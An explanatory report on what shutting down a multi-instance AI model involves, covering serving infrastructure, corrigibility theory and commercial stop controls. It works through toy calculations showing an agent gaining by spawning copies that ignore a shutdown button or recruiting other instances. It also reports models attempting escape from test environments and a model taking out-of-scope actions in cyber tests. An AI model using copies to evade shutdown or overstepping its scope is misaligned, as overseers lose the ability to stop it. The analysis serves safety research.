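# What counts as shutting down an AI system that runs as many instances and copies

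## How one AI model comes to run in many places at once

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it, temporarily or permanently. Overseers want to be able to do this so that they can end harmful or mistaken behaviour before it does more damage. AI safety researchers therefore study corrigibility, the property of an AI system that does not resist when the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. What has to stop is clear when a system runs on a single machine with a single switch, but less clear for a present-day AI model. Its developer can copy it exactly, run the copies on hundreds of computers to answer thousands of people at once, and sell access through other firms, whose customers may make new models from it. Someone who orders "the model" shut down could mean any of these copies, services or new models, and whoever carries out the order could understand it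 differently.

### From a file of numbers to a service

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and similar products, consists mainly of its weights: a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to any input. During training, a program repeatedly feeds text through the model, compares the output with a target (usually the next word of the text) and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. The result is a file. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a critique of a Californian AI bill, stressed that this file does nothing until a program multiplies the weights with an input. The first three weights of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, are 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0004. The program that runs Llama 3 has fewer than 300 lines.

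To run the model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. A large model can fill eight of them. Each loaded copy that is ready to answer requests is called a replica. One replica cannot serve a large public, so the operator loads the same weights many times and uses a scheduler to send each incoming request to one of the replicas. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scheduler of the same name that the team built at the Chinese company Tencent, describes this as the normal layout of a service at scale.

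Operators routinely stop and start replicas for reasons unrelated to safety. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system from the Chinese firm Ant Group that puts an idle replica to sleep, freeing its GPUs in about one second but keeping the weights in the computer's ordinary memory. A sleeping replica of the large model GLM-5.2, spread over eight GPUs, may look switched off but can wake in about four seconds, whereas a start from nothing takes more than four minutes. The researchers replayed a week of traffic to rarely used models and found that if the system put each one to sleep after 60 seconds without a request, new requests would wake a typical GPU about 99 times a day. About 3,000 of the 4,000 GPUs the researchers studied also held models that received no real traffic, which the platform kept loaded for later tests or in case it had to go back to them.

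An instance is one running conversation or agent run, with its own context, memory and permissions. In an agent run, the model takes a series of steps, such as searching files or running programs, with little human input. Engineering papers often use "instance" to mean a loaded copy of the model, which this report calls a replica. The difference matters because one replica usually serves many instances at once. With continuous batching, a replica works on a group of replies together and takes in new requests as they arrive, without waiting for the group to finish. Instances can also start other instances, called subagents, to do part of their work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents for a single task.

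Users reach a replica only through a deployment, such as an app, a programming interface (API) through which other software sends requests, or a cloud partner's service. Howard also counts a company's internal use of its own model as a deployment, and notes that one deployment can be built on another, as when other firms build products on a developer's API. Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, had several deployments from the start. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), sold it through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, and Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced it on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, models run in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer that wanted to stop those replicas would presumably have to ask Amazon.

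A product name doesn't reliably identify the model that is running. AWS describes Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to a small group of customers, as the same model as Fable 5 without its safety classifiers, which are filters around the model. Withdrawing "Fable 5" could therefore leave the same model running under another name. One name can also refer to different weights over time. For its older models, Anthropic offers short names such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the most recent dated snapshot. A version is one fixed set of weights released under a name, and releasing a new version does not remove the old one. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have since appeared, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page still lists the original as active, with retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027.

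The last group is derivatives, the models that people make from another model's weights or outputs. The most common method is fine-tuning, ordinary training that starts from existing weights instead of random ones. It can take very little compute. Howard gives the example of Dolphin, a fine-tune of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B that took roughly 0.03% of the original's training time. When asked about Taiwan, Qwen 2 answered that Taiwan had never been a country, while Dolphin answered that it was a sovereign state. People also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model so that it runs on smaller machines. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a routine service. AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* explains that when a customer tunes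 a model on Bedrock, Amazon creates a private copy for that customer.

### How a conversation moves between machines

The weights of a deployed model normally stay the same while it answers, and nothing that a user types alters them. What makes one conversation different from another is the text that the replica receives. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that the interface is stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software must send the whole conversation again at every turn. Zou and colleagues write the same rule for agents as a formula:

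*c*ᵢ₊₁ = *c*ᵢ ⊕ *y*ᵢ ⊕ *o*ᵢ ⊕ *u*ᵢ

The context of each new request consists of the previous request's context, followed by the model's reply, the outputs of any tools the agent used and any new instruction from the user. Because this context contains everything the model needs, any replica of the same version can take the next turn. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) repeats an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which one pass of a conversation runs in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. Beckmann and Butlin use the term "virtual instance" for the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on, and this is the sense of "instance" that matters for shutdown.

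A replica does build up something of its own while it reads. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it computes vectors that later tokens will draw on and stores them in a working memory called the KV cache. A single request of 64,000 tokens to Tencent's model Hy3 fills 10 gigabytes. In Tencent's records, 80.6% of agent requests could reuse the stored work for at least nine tenths of their text. The cache only saves the system from repeating computation, so a conversation can move to another machine without it. A system can copy the cache across the network or, as *Mell* (2025) describes, send only the tokens and have the new machine recompute the cache, which sends less data but takes more computation. Beckmann and Butlin regard the second method as standard practice and note that it reproduces almost exactly the same internal state, provided the weights are the same. A different model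 would have to build its own cache from the transcript and might continue the conversation quite differently.

A conversation can even move to another machine in the middle of a reply. *Llumnix* (2024) does this by copying the finished part of the cache while the old machine continues writing. Because the cache only grows, just one step's worth remains to be sent at the end. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) applies live migration to shutdown in the engineer's sense, which is taking a replica out of service. When an operator wants to do this, the scheduler treats the replica as infinitely overloaded and moves its requests to other replicas, where the conversations continue. The replica stops once it has no requests left.

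Stopping machines, then, doesn't necessarily stop an instance, which can persist through periods when no machine is working on it. While an agent waits for a tool to finish or for its user to reply, there may be no computation going on for it except in the tool. If an operator cut the power to every replica during such a pause, the transcript would still be on the customer's computer and could be sent to any replica loaded later. Some services store part of this record with the provider. Anthropic's message threads, a test feature, keep the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Agents may also keep notes, files and passwords elsewhere, and a restarted agent would need those as well as the transcript to pick up where it left off.

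### Five readings of "shut it down"

Anthropic tries to give Claude good goals, and Arbel and colleagues ask which Claude that is. It could be the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation thread. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these, if any, is the agent. Whoever writes a shutdown order has to settle a more practical matter, the unit of shutdown, which is what must stop for the shutdown to count as done. The five main candidates are one instance, all the instances running at the time, a deployment, all copies of the weights, and all derivatives.

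An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a company trains a model called M and sells it through three deployments, its own service and those of two cloud partners. Across all three, M runs on 200 replicas that serve 50 instances each, for a total of 10,000 instances at any moment. The company keeps six stored files of the weights, counting those at its partners. It also hosts 40 fine-tunes that customers have made from M, each with its own weights and replicas. Later, the company releases the weights of M, making it an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. People download them 100,000 times.

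| What "shut down M" refers to | What the company must do before the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | End one of the 10,000 runs | Nothing, if the run is on the company's or a partner's replicas |
| All concurrent instances | End all 10,000 runs on the 200 replicas | Every run on a downloader's machine |
| A deployment | Close one of three services; the other two may continue | Any service that a downloader has opened |
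| All copies of the weights | Erase six stored files and clear 200 loaded copies, 206 in all | 100,000 more copies, if each downloader kept exactly one |
| All derivatives | Stop M and the 40 hosted fine-tunes, and find any model distilled from M's outputs | An unknown number of fine-tunes, merges and compressed models |

A later row in the table does not always include everything in the row before it, as the second and third rows show. Ending all 10,000 instances clears the replicas, but if the three services stay open, the next customer message starts a new instance. Closing the company's own service prevents new instances there for as long as it stays closed, but does not end the instances that run through the partners. The company may not control when those end. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on the platforms that Anthropic operates, with a note that partner-operated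 platforms set their own retirement schedules.

The phrase "the weights" in the fourth row can mislead, because it suggests a file in storage. The 200 replicas work from copies in memory and would keep answering after the company had erased all six files. If the company cleared the replicas but kept the files, an operator could load M again within minutes. Sometimes the loaded copies are the only ones. Shi and colleagues describe a kind of training in which each step produces a new set of weights that exists only in the running replicas, and a new replica gets its copy from one of them. An inventory limited to stored files would miss those weights.

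Even the first row, the smallest, requires a decision about subagents. If the instance has started ten of them, they are also instances and count among the 10,000, but an order to stop "this run" may or may not include them.

The release adds copies and also changes whose help the company needs. Before it, the company can shut M down under the first four readings with the help of two known partners. Afterwards, it depends on strangers for every reading that includes the downloaded copies, and Howard notes that there is no technical way to confine released weights to a chosen group or to prevent anyone from fine-tuning them. The fifth reading was difficult even before the release, because a customer can distil M through an ordinary paid account and the company might never learn of it. The 40 fine-tunes on the company's own servers each have a full set of weights, so they would still be answering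 their customers even if the company ended every instance of M, closed all three services and erased all 206 copies.

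## What theories of corrigibility assume is being shut down

The theory of corrigibility grew out of a much simpler case than a company running 10,000 instances of one model. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its standard form, with one agent, one shutdown button and a group of programmers who may press it. An agent can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop its programmers from switching it off. They used the button to represent this general difficulty and did not expect engineers to attach one to real agents.

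### One agent and one button

The agent in the model acts twice. It takes a first action *a*₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action *a*₂. Each time, it chooses whatever has the highest expected value under a utility function *U*, a rule that gives a number to every combination of actions and observation. The programmers build *U* from two parts. *U*ₙ describes the normal task, possibly with mistakes, and *U*ₛ rewards the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues set five conditions:

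1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. *U* must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to construct subagents and successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise *U*ₙ.

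Condition 4, the subagent condition, matters most for copies. A "subagent" is any agent that another agent builds, whether a copy of itself or a simple program for controlling a crane. In the simplest version of the model, *U*ₛ depends only on *a*₂, which determines whether the original hardware shuts down. Once the agent can build other agents, Soares and colleagues make *U*ₛ depend on *a*₁ as well, because an agent that has already built an unstoppable successor has not really shut down when its own machine turns off. So as early as 2015, shutdown meant stopping the agent and whatever it had built.

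"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) only loosely describes what stopping involves. In its example, an agent that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world saves itself to disk and turns off the power. This is a suspension, since someone could load the same agent again the next day. The paper's formal model ends after the agent's second action, *a*₂, so it cannot represent a restart or distinguish suspension from deletion.

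### When making a copy pays

A small calculation shows why the subagent condition is needed. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to agent A, and that with probability 0.5 someone presses A's button before A finishes. A can give up 0.1 of that value to make a copy, B, which will finish the task if nobody stops it.

| What A does | What happens to B | Expected value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no copy | There is no B | 0.5 |
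| Makes a copy | B ignores the button | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Makes a copy | B obeys a button of its own, which someone presses independently with probability 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65 |
| Makes a copy | B stops whenever A stops | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

If B ignores the button, A makes the copy. A then has no reason to interfere with its own button, because it expects 0.9 whether or not anyone presses it. A shuts down promptly when told to, and the task continues. A therefore satisfies conditions 1 to 3, which are about its behaviour towards its own button. If B has to stop too, A does not make the copy, because doing so would lose 0.1 for no gain.

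In the row with two separate buttons, B is perfectly obedient, but A still gains by making B because the task now fails only if someone presses both buttons. A second copy would raise the expected value slightly more, to 0.675. The subagent condition requires that new agents "also obey shutdown commands", which leaves unclear whether B must obey commands addressed to B or to A. An example elsewhere in the paper suggests the stricter reading. In it, construction machinery should halt when someone presses *the* button, meaning the one that stops the agent in charge.

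This assumes that A wants the task finished and does not mind who finishes it. Most goals in this literature are like this, such as making paperclips or adding money to a user's bank account. If A instead values only work it does itself, B's work is worth nothing to it. Making a copy then lowers the expected value to 0.4 whatever B does, so A makes no copy. But A now has more to lose from its own shutdown. If it could disable its button at a loss of 0.1, its expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and a copy would no longer be an easier substitute. A goal that refers to the agent itself therefore removes A's reason to copy itself but not its reason to resist shutdown. Such a goal also needs a definition of "itself". If A counts any run of the same weights as A, then B's work is A's work, and making a copy again gives an expected value of 0.9.

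### Attempts to remove the incentive

Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being stopped. If nobody presses the button, *U* equals *U*ₙ. If somebody does, *U* equals *U*ₛ plus a correction:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]

The correction makes the agent expect the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any value to change the probability of a press. It chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button. This works in the two-copy case because, if nobody presses the button, A is sure to finish alone, and making a copy would lower the value from 1 to 0.9.

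The problem arises when A has an ordinary reason to want help. Suppose that the finished work is worth 1.2 with B's help, that making the copy reduces this by 0.10, and that connecting B to the shutdown button reduces it by another 0.01. A then leaves B unconnected, because that gives it 1.10 instead of 1.09. Increasing the penalty for this in *U*ₛ does not help, because the correction grows by the same amount and cancels the increase. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will accept any loss in its ability to shut down in exchange for any gain in normal work, however small, so utility indifference fails the subagent condition entirely.

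An agent might instead treat the press as information. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop is evidence that continuing may turn out very badly, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would revise its plans accordingly. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the requirement to preserve shutdown as a system evolves, but the argument extends to copies. Let *v* be the value that A expects the finished task to have if someone presses the button. Making a B that ignores the button is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*v* − 0.1, which is more than 0.5 only if *v* is above 0.2. An agent that took a press as strong evidence against the task would not want a copy to finish it.

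This depends on the agent being roughly right about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies what happens when it is wrong. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system tries to maximise a human's reward while learning from the human what that reward is. In Carey's games, a programming error gives the system the wrong reward function 10% of the time, and in half of those cases the error leads to an outcome with a reward of −50 for the human. This lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5, and because the human can never gain more than 2, the human should expect a loss. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can expect a gain of 0.9. But the instruction works only in certain states, and the faulty system avoids those states when Carey adds a path around them.

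Carey then gives the system as much utility for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on, which is a simple form of utility indifference. If bypassing the button would slightly lower the system's utility, it accepts shutdown. If bypassing the button would bring a slight gain, for instance because the system can use the button's parts for something else, it does so, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. Carey points out that the same game also describes a system that can remove the parts of itself that carry out shutdown, so this version of indifference does not preserve shutdown in subagents either. These are toy games with numbers chosen to illustrate the problem, and we can't infer from them how often such a gain would be available. They do show that matching the utility of shutdown to that of carrying on doesn't stop the system from bypassing the button when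 doing so brings even a small gain.

### What later definitions count as the agent

Later work has treated the boundary of the agent in different ways. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, leaves out the broader demands of corrigibility, including the one about created agents, and concentrates on agents that do not resist shutdown. Thornley proposes training them to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. The agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, so in practice it chooses between them at random.

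POST and some further assumptions about competent agents imply what Thornley calls neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability from one length to another. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting gives the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But if the agent's life is short, it makes one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting, and if its life is long, it makes three by allowing and two by resisting. Allowing is better at each length, so a neutral agent allows shutdown.

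Whether a neutral agent A would make an agent B that ignores the shutdown button depends on when A's life ends and what A counts as part of that life.

| When the trajectory ends | Short life: no copy / copy | Long life: no copy / copy | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| When A stops, and B's later work counts | 0 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 | Makes the copy |
| When A stops, and B's later work does not count | 0 / −0.1 | 1 / 0.9 | Makes no copy |
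| When the last copy stops | 0 / −0.1 | 1 / 0.9 | Makes no copy |

In the first row, neither option is better at both lengths, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice. Thornley's stronger rule for such cases has the agent add up the values at the different lengths and ignore how likely each length is. If A values a finished task equally at both lengths, copying scores 1.8 and not copying scores 1. A therefore makes the copy, accepting a sacrifice to make a short life matter less rather than to change the length of its own life. In the last row, by contrast, the copy is an attempt to lengthen the trajectory, and neutrality rules it out as long as there is any chance that everything stops early anyway.

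Thornley does not clearly choose between these readings. The paper lists agents that copy themselves to new servers among those that resist shutdown, which suits the last row, but it later discusses copies as new agents. Thornley argues that an exact copy of a neutral agent will also be neutral, and that a copy with different preferences would be hard to make, since the original would need some sort of training process and human overseers could watch for that. This is a good answer to the worry that B will resist its own shutdown, but in the two-copy case B may still be running simply because nobody has pressed its button.

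Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up useful work. In test worlds where an agent can lengthen the game and collect more coins, a neutral agent still picks the short game part of the time, however many coins the long one offers. If the trajectory is defined by the last copy, a neutral agent would also refuse to spend anything on a spare run as protection against an ordinary crash.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build subagents into the definition of shutdown. Their running example is a future chatbot, trained to keep people talking, which might respond to a request to shut down by opening a new chat window. They separate the agent's decision to obey from the event of shutdown, *S*, and *S* = 0 means that the system "and any subagents" has shut down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

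- It is obedient: if the human requests shutdown, *S* = 0 follows with probability 1.
- It ensures vigilance, so that the human does request shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping.
- It is cautious, meaning that the human's expected utility if the system shuts down is at least zero, so the agent cannot make itself indispensable.

They prove that any agent with these properties has a non-negative expected value for the human. In the two-copy case, A fails the obedience requirement unless B stops with it, even if A's own run ended immediately, and even if B has a separate button that no one has pressed.

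The definition also helps to identify better designs. Carey and Everitt compare utility indifference with causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both a world where the human has requested shutdown and a world where the human has not, and disregards its own influence on which one occurs. In the earlier example, connecting the helper, B, to the button lowers the agent's score by 0.01. If the agent also loses *k* when anything is still running after a shutdown request, it scores 1.09 with B connected and 1.10 − *k* with B unconnected, so it connects B whenever *k* is above 0.01. The penalty works here because causal indifference lacks the correction that cancels it in utility indifference.

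The model is harder to apply to copies that A did not create. It has a single agent, and a run that a customer started is not obviously A's subagent. If *S* excludes such runs, A can count as shut down while thousands of them continue. The caution requirement assumes that the human is no worse off than zero after the shutdown, and A may be unable to guarantee this because the remaining runs could do harm. If *S* includes them, A can obey only by ensuring with certainty that runs it does not control will stop. In either case, the theorem remains true, but an assumption it needs may be false.

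*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models copying as an action. The agent plays a multi-round game with a human and can "spawn" a new process from source code, weights or a prompt. The state of the game includes a list of all active subagents. The agent has five values in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. For the agent to be corrigible, every subagent it spawns must meet the same safety conditions in all later rounds. Because deference means proposing an action and waiting for approval, the agent would also have to ask before spawning a subagent.

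Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound is proportional to the agent's learning and planning errors, and it grows with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 40% as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.4), ten rounds multiply the errors by about 6,360, on top of a factor that depends on how far apart the priorities are. The bound is therefore informative only if the errors are tiny.

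Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new process inherits these values word for word, so the theorem assumes good behaviour in subagents rather than deriving it from the values. Once either player chooses "off", the whole game enters a state that it never leaves, so by definition no copy can keep running. In a real system, somebody would have to build the connection that carries one "off" to every process on the list. Only spawning adds to that list, so a copy started by an operator is not on it. Nayebi does consider outsiders who overwrite an agent's values, and proves that no general procedure can determine, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A stranger who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them could produce such an agent.

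### Copies that the agent did not make

A defender of these theories can say that the subagent condition already solves the problem of copies because it applies to each generation. If A may create B only when B obeys shutdown commands, and B is bound by the same rule, then no chain of copying leads out of human control. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) divides the condition into two requirements. The agent must not build subagents that nobody can shut down, and its successors must have shutdown behaviour of their own. The paper's agent meets the second requirement because it acquires an incentive to protect the reward function that specifies its shutdown behaviour. The full result depends on several assumptions, including physical design measures, but it suggests that the condition may be achievable.

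But operators, rather than agents, start most copies. In the invented example of model M, the company loaded the 200 replicas, and most of the 10,000 instances would exist because a customer sent a message. An instance that never starts a subagent automatically satisfies the subagent condition. If someone stops that instance, the other 9,999 keep running without any agent having broken a rule.

The defender can reply that all 10,000 instances have the same weights, so if training has made one of them corrigible, the others probably are too, and the operator only has to send the command to each. I think this is right about the agents' willingness to stop, but shutting down M now takes 10,000 commands, so the theory also has to assume that the operator's list is complete and that every command arrives. If each command had a 99.9% chance of arriving, about ten instances would probably keep running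 even though all of them were corrigible.

Existing copies also give A an option that the subagent condition does not clearly cover. Instead of making B and losing 0.1, A could leave a note asking a running instance to finish the task. If A loses 0.01 by leaving the note and the other instance is sure to finish, A expects 0.99 without having constructed anything. Carey and Everitt warn more generally that switching a system off may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. To close this gap, the condition would have to cover agents that A recruits as well as those it builds. Experiments would be needed to find out whether present-day models would use copies in this way.

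Tests of shutdown behaviour often use the same narrow unit as the theory. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a chosen point and inserts a request to stop. The test counts a stop if the request is genuine and the agent replies with a command to terminate. This measures willingness to end one conversation, so an agent could score perfectly while any number of other instances continued the same job.

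Revising the theory to make A responsible for every copy of its weights, whoever started it, would give A a reason to look for other instances and interfere with them, which few operators would want. Soares and colleagues saw a related danger in telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, since it might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. It seems more sensible to hold A responsible only for the agents it builds or recruits and leave the rest to the operator, who can at least record what is running on its own machines.

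## Stopping one running instance or all of them

If an agent is responsible only for the agents it builds or recruits, its operator has to stop all the others. An operator can quickly cut off the computation for one conversation, but the same conversation may continue on another machine an hour later, or another instance may finish the job. So it isn't obvious when the operator can report that a run has stopped.

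### When a run has ended

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) identifies an instance by the user who started it and its context window, the text the model can take into account. A chat session therefore remains one instance as long as the user keeps adding to it. Asking for a different version of a reply creates a new instance, because the conversation then has two histories that can continue separately. A user who generates three versions of a reply and continues from each has three instances with the same earlier conversation. If the operator stops one, the other two still contain everything from before the split.

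A run is paused when no replica is computing for it but somebody can still load its context and continue with the same permissions, and it has ended when nobody can. The two states look the same on the machine because the GPU does nothing for the run in either case. To end a paused run, the operator has to withdraw its permissions and either erase the saved context or refuse to load it.

This is harder if the customer has kept a transcript. Chan and colleagues note that a user can copy an old instance's inputs into a new one without using the provider's reloading function. The result would look like a new conversation to the company that runs M, the model in the earlier example. The company could compare new conversations with old ones to find copies, but Chan and colleagues think measures this invasive may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. Withdrawing permissions is simpler.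 If the old passwords no longer work, a run rebuilt from a transcript can still discuss the task but can't do the parts that need access.

The reason for a pause also matters. *Update agent status*, a developer page for Notion's workspace software, lists an administrator's decision, a credit limit and too many failures among the possible reasons. An agent paused because its workspace ran out of credit might start again when somebody buys more, so an administrator who wants it to stay off can't rely on that pause.

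A task may continue after the run working on it has ended for good. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but shared their discoveries and picked up where others had left off. When one agent's notes are enough for another to continue the task, ending the first agent's run only changes which agent does it. To stop the task itself, an operator has to find the notes and every instance that has read them.

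### What else has to stop

Suppose that a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. It should order 100 pumps, but someone has typed 1,000. By the time anyone notices, the agent has:

- started three subagents to negotiate with suppliers;
- scheduled a job that checks prices at two o'clock every morning;
- saved "1,000 pumps needed" in a memory that the firm's other agents use;
- obtained an access token, a temporary digital pass, for the ordering system;
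- put two orders in a queue for a manager to approve.

Ending the agent's own run would deal with none of these.

The three subagents have their own contexts and can keep negotiating. Under the theory of corrigibility, an agent should build only subagents that obey shutdown commands, but somebody still has to send the commands, and the subagents may not all run on one company's machines. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude agent that tries to speed up a home internet connection by starting 17 copies of itself and consulting agents built on two other makers' models. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the small agents no longer exist. To stop the whole group, someone would have needed help from several companies while it was still running. For that, the operator needs a list of subagents that the system updates whenever a new one starts.

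A scheduled job can outlast the agent that created it, because its timer runs without a language model. It could start a new instance at two in the morning with the same mistaken number. Work in progress may also be spread over several parts of a system. A post in the ServiceNow Community, about ServiceNow's platform for automating office work, advises administrators to find and terminate certain background jobs, then open a separate table of the agents' plans and cancel any that are stuck "In Progress".

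The operator needs to correct the shared memory, since every agent that reads it may repeat the error. Erasing the whole memory would also remove correct entries that other agents need. The operator could instead block new writing, copy the contents for the investigation and then correct the wrong entry. Agents that have already read the wrong number still have it in their contexts, so the operator has to correct or stop them too.

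Stopping an agent doesn't always cancel its credentials, the passwords and tokens that give it access to other systems. According to GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, documentation from a small software vendor, an administrator can suspend an agent or permanently revoke it, but tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire. If the purchasing agent received a one-hour token at noon and the firm revoked the agent at 12:10, anything that held the token could use it for another 50 minutes. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server by hand so the agent can't obtain new tokens.

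The two queued orders are easy to overlook because they are only waiting for approval. A manager could approve both the next morning, long after the agent has stopped. AgentValet's *Suspend all agents* describes a control that prevents this. When a user suspends the agents, calls in progress fail at the next request and queued approvals expire unanswered.

If the firm ends the main run first and discards its context, it may lose the only record of which subagents and jobs the agent started. A safer order would be to save the transcript, withdraw the credentials, freeze the queue and the timer, and then end the subagents and the main run.

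### Finding the right instance

To stop one instance among 10,000, an operator has to tell it apart from the rest. A product name doesn't distinguish between instances, and neither does a user account if one person runs several agents. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID with a unique identifier and a set of attributes. These could include safety documentation, earlier incidents and links to the instances that it created or that created it.

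The suggested identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to each instance. For model M, "M:0427" might identify one run, and a command addressed to every identifier beginning with "M" would cover all runs. A fine-tuned version would get a different system part with a link to the original. An instance that a user saves and reloads would keep its identifier, because its past incidents may help explain its later behavior. Two branches of a conversation would get separate identifiers linked to their common ancestor, so an operator could stop one branch or follow the links to stop them all.

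Chan and colleagues give an example of how this would help with shutdown. An agent that makes recommendations for a user malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service can revoke the agent's access, but the agent can move on to services it hasn't used before. If it carries an ID, the affected services can report the same agent to the deployer, the company that runs it, which can investigate and shut it down. Chan and colleagues add that the deployer might not respond. The ID doesn't give the services any power over the deployer's machines.

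*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) likens agent IDs to process IDs, the numbers an operating system uses to monitor or restrict one running program. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates how much control agent IDs give, because an operating system both assigns the numbers and controls the processes. An agent can use services from many companies, and attackers could steal its ID. If a service acted on a stolen ID without checking it, it might block an innocent user's agent while the attacker's kept running. People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, and the paper largely leaves that case to future work.

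### What commercial stop controls reach

The controls that companies already use differ widely in how much they stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts by a model to escape a test environment. It blocks the attempted action, ends the task and alerts a human, while other tasks can continue. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a command that a developer can use to terminate one specified session of an agent. The agent's other sessions would need their own commands. AgentValet's control covers every active agent in one customer's account, but not the same model in other customers' accounts.

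MuleSoft, a company whose software connects business systems, has a product that acts on an agent's identity. Its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies that a customer applies to a model proxy, a gateway through which agents send requests to a model. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. The other, called Agent Kill Switch, blocks a flagged agent from the proxy only after a person has reviewed the case and chosen to quarantine the agent. The customer can reverse a quarantine in seconds.

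MuleSoft describes quarantine as stopping the agent from acting, which is roughly true of new decisions, because an agent that can't reach its model can't work out its next step. But the block applies only at proxies that have the policy, so an agent that can reach a model another way is not fully contained. The documentation also doesn't describe any effect on a command that is already running, a scheduled job or a password for another system. In the pump example, quarantine would stop the main agent from negotiating further but might leave the two orders in the queue.

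The block also depends on how the customer assigns identities. MuleSoft tells customers to register each agent with a unique name and ID, and the kill switch blocks only exact matches. If a customer gave 50 instances the same identity, quarantine would cut off all 50. If each subagent had its own identity, blocking the parent would leave the subagents connected. The customer therefore determines what the kill switch will stop by choosing what to register as one agent, perhaps months before anyone uses the switch.

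### Choosing the unit by the location of the fault

An operator with controls of every size still has to choose one. The best guide is where the fault lies, since a stop should cover everything that shares the fault and, where possible, spare the rest. For M, the main possibilities are these:

| Where the fault lies | What shares it | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in one conversation | That instance, its branches and any subagents that received the instruction | The run and everything it started |
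| An entry in a shared memory | Every instance that has read the entry, even if it uses another model | Those instances, and further reading of the entry |
| The settings of one service | All instances in that service | New and running instances there, but not at the two partners |
| The weights | All 10,000 instances | Every instance of M |

Ending a single run can be enough when the fault is in that run's context. If the manufacturer corrects the number of pumps and starts again with a clean context, there is no reason to expect the same mistake, and the other 9,999 instances never received the bad instruction. If the fault is in the weights, a new instance has it too, so ending the run and starting another achieves very little.

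A fault shared by all instances can be hard to tell from a fault in one, because it may appear in only some of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge 43 times, and in nine of those runs it took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Someone who looked at the other 34 runs might have concluded that the fault was limited to those nine instances, even though all 43 used the same model. If each run independently has a 9 in 43 chance (about 21%) of such an action, an overseer who tries the model five times will see nothing wrong about 31% of the time.

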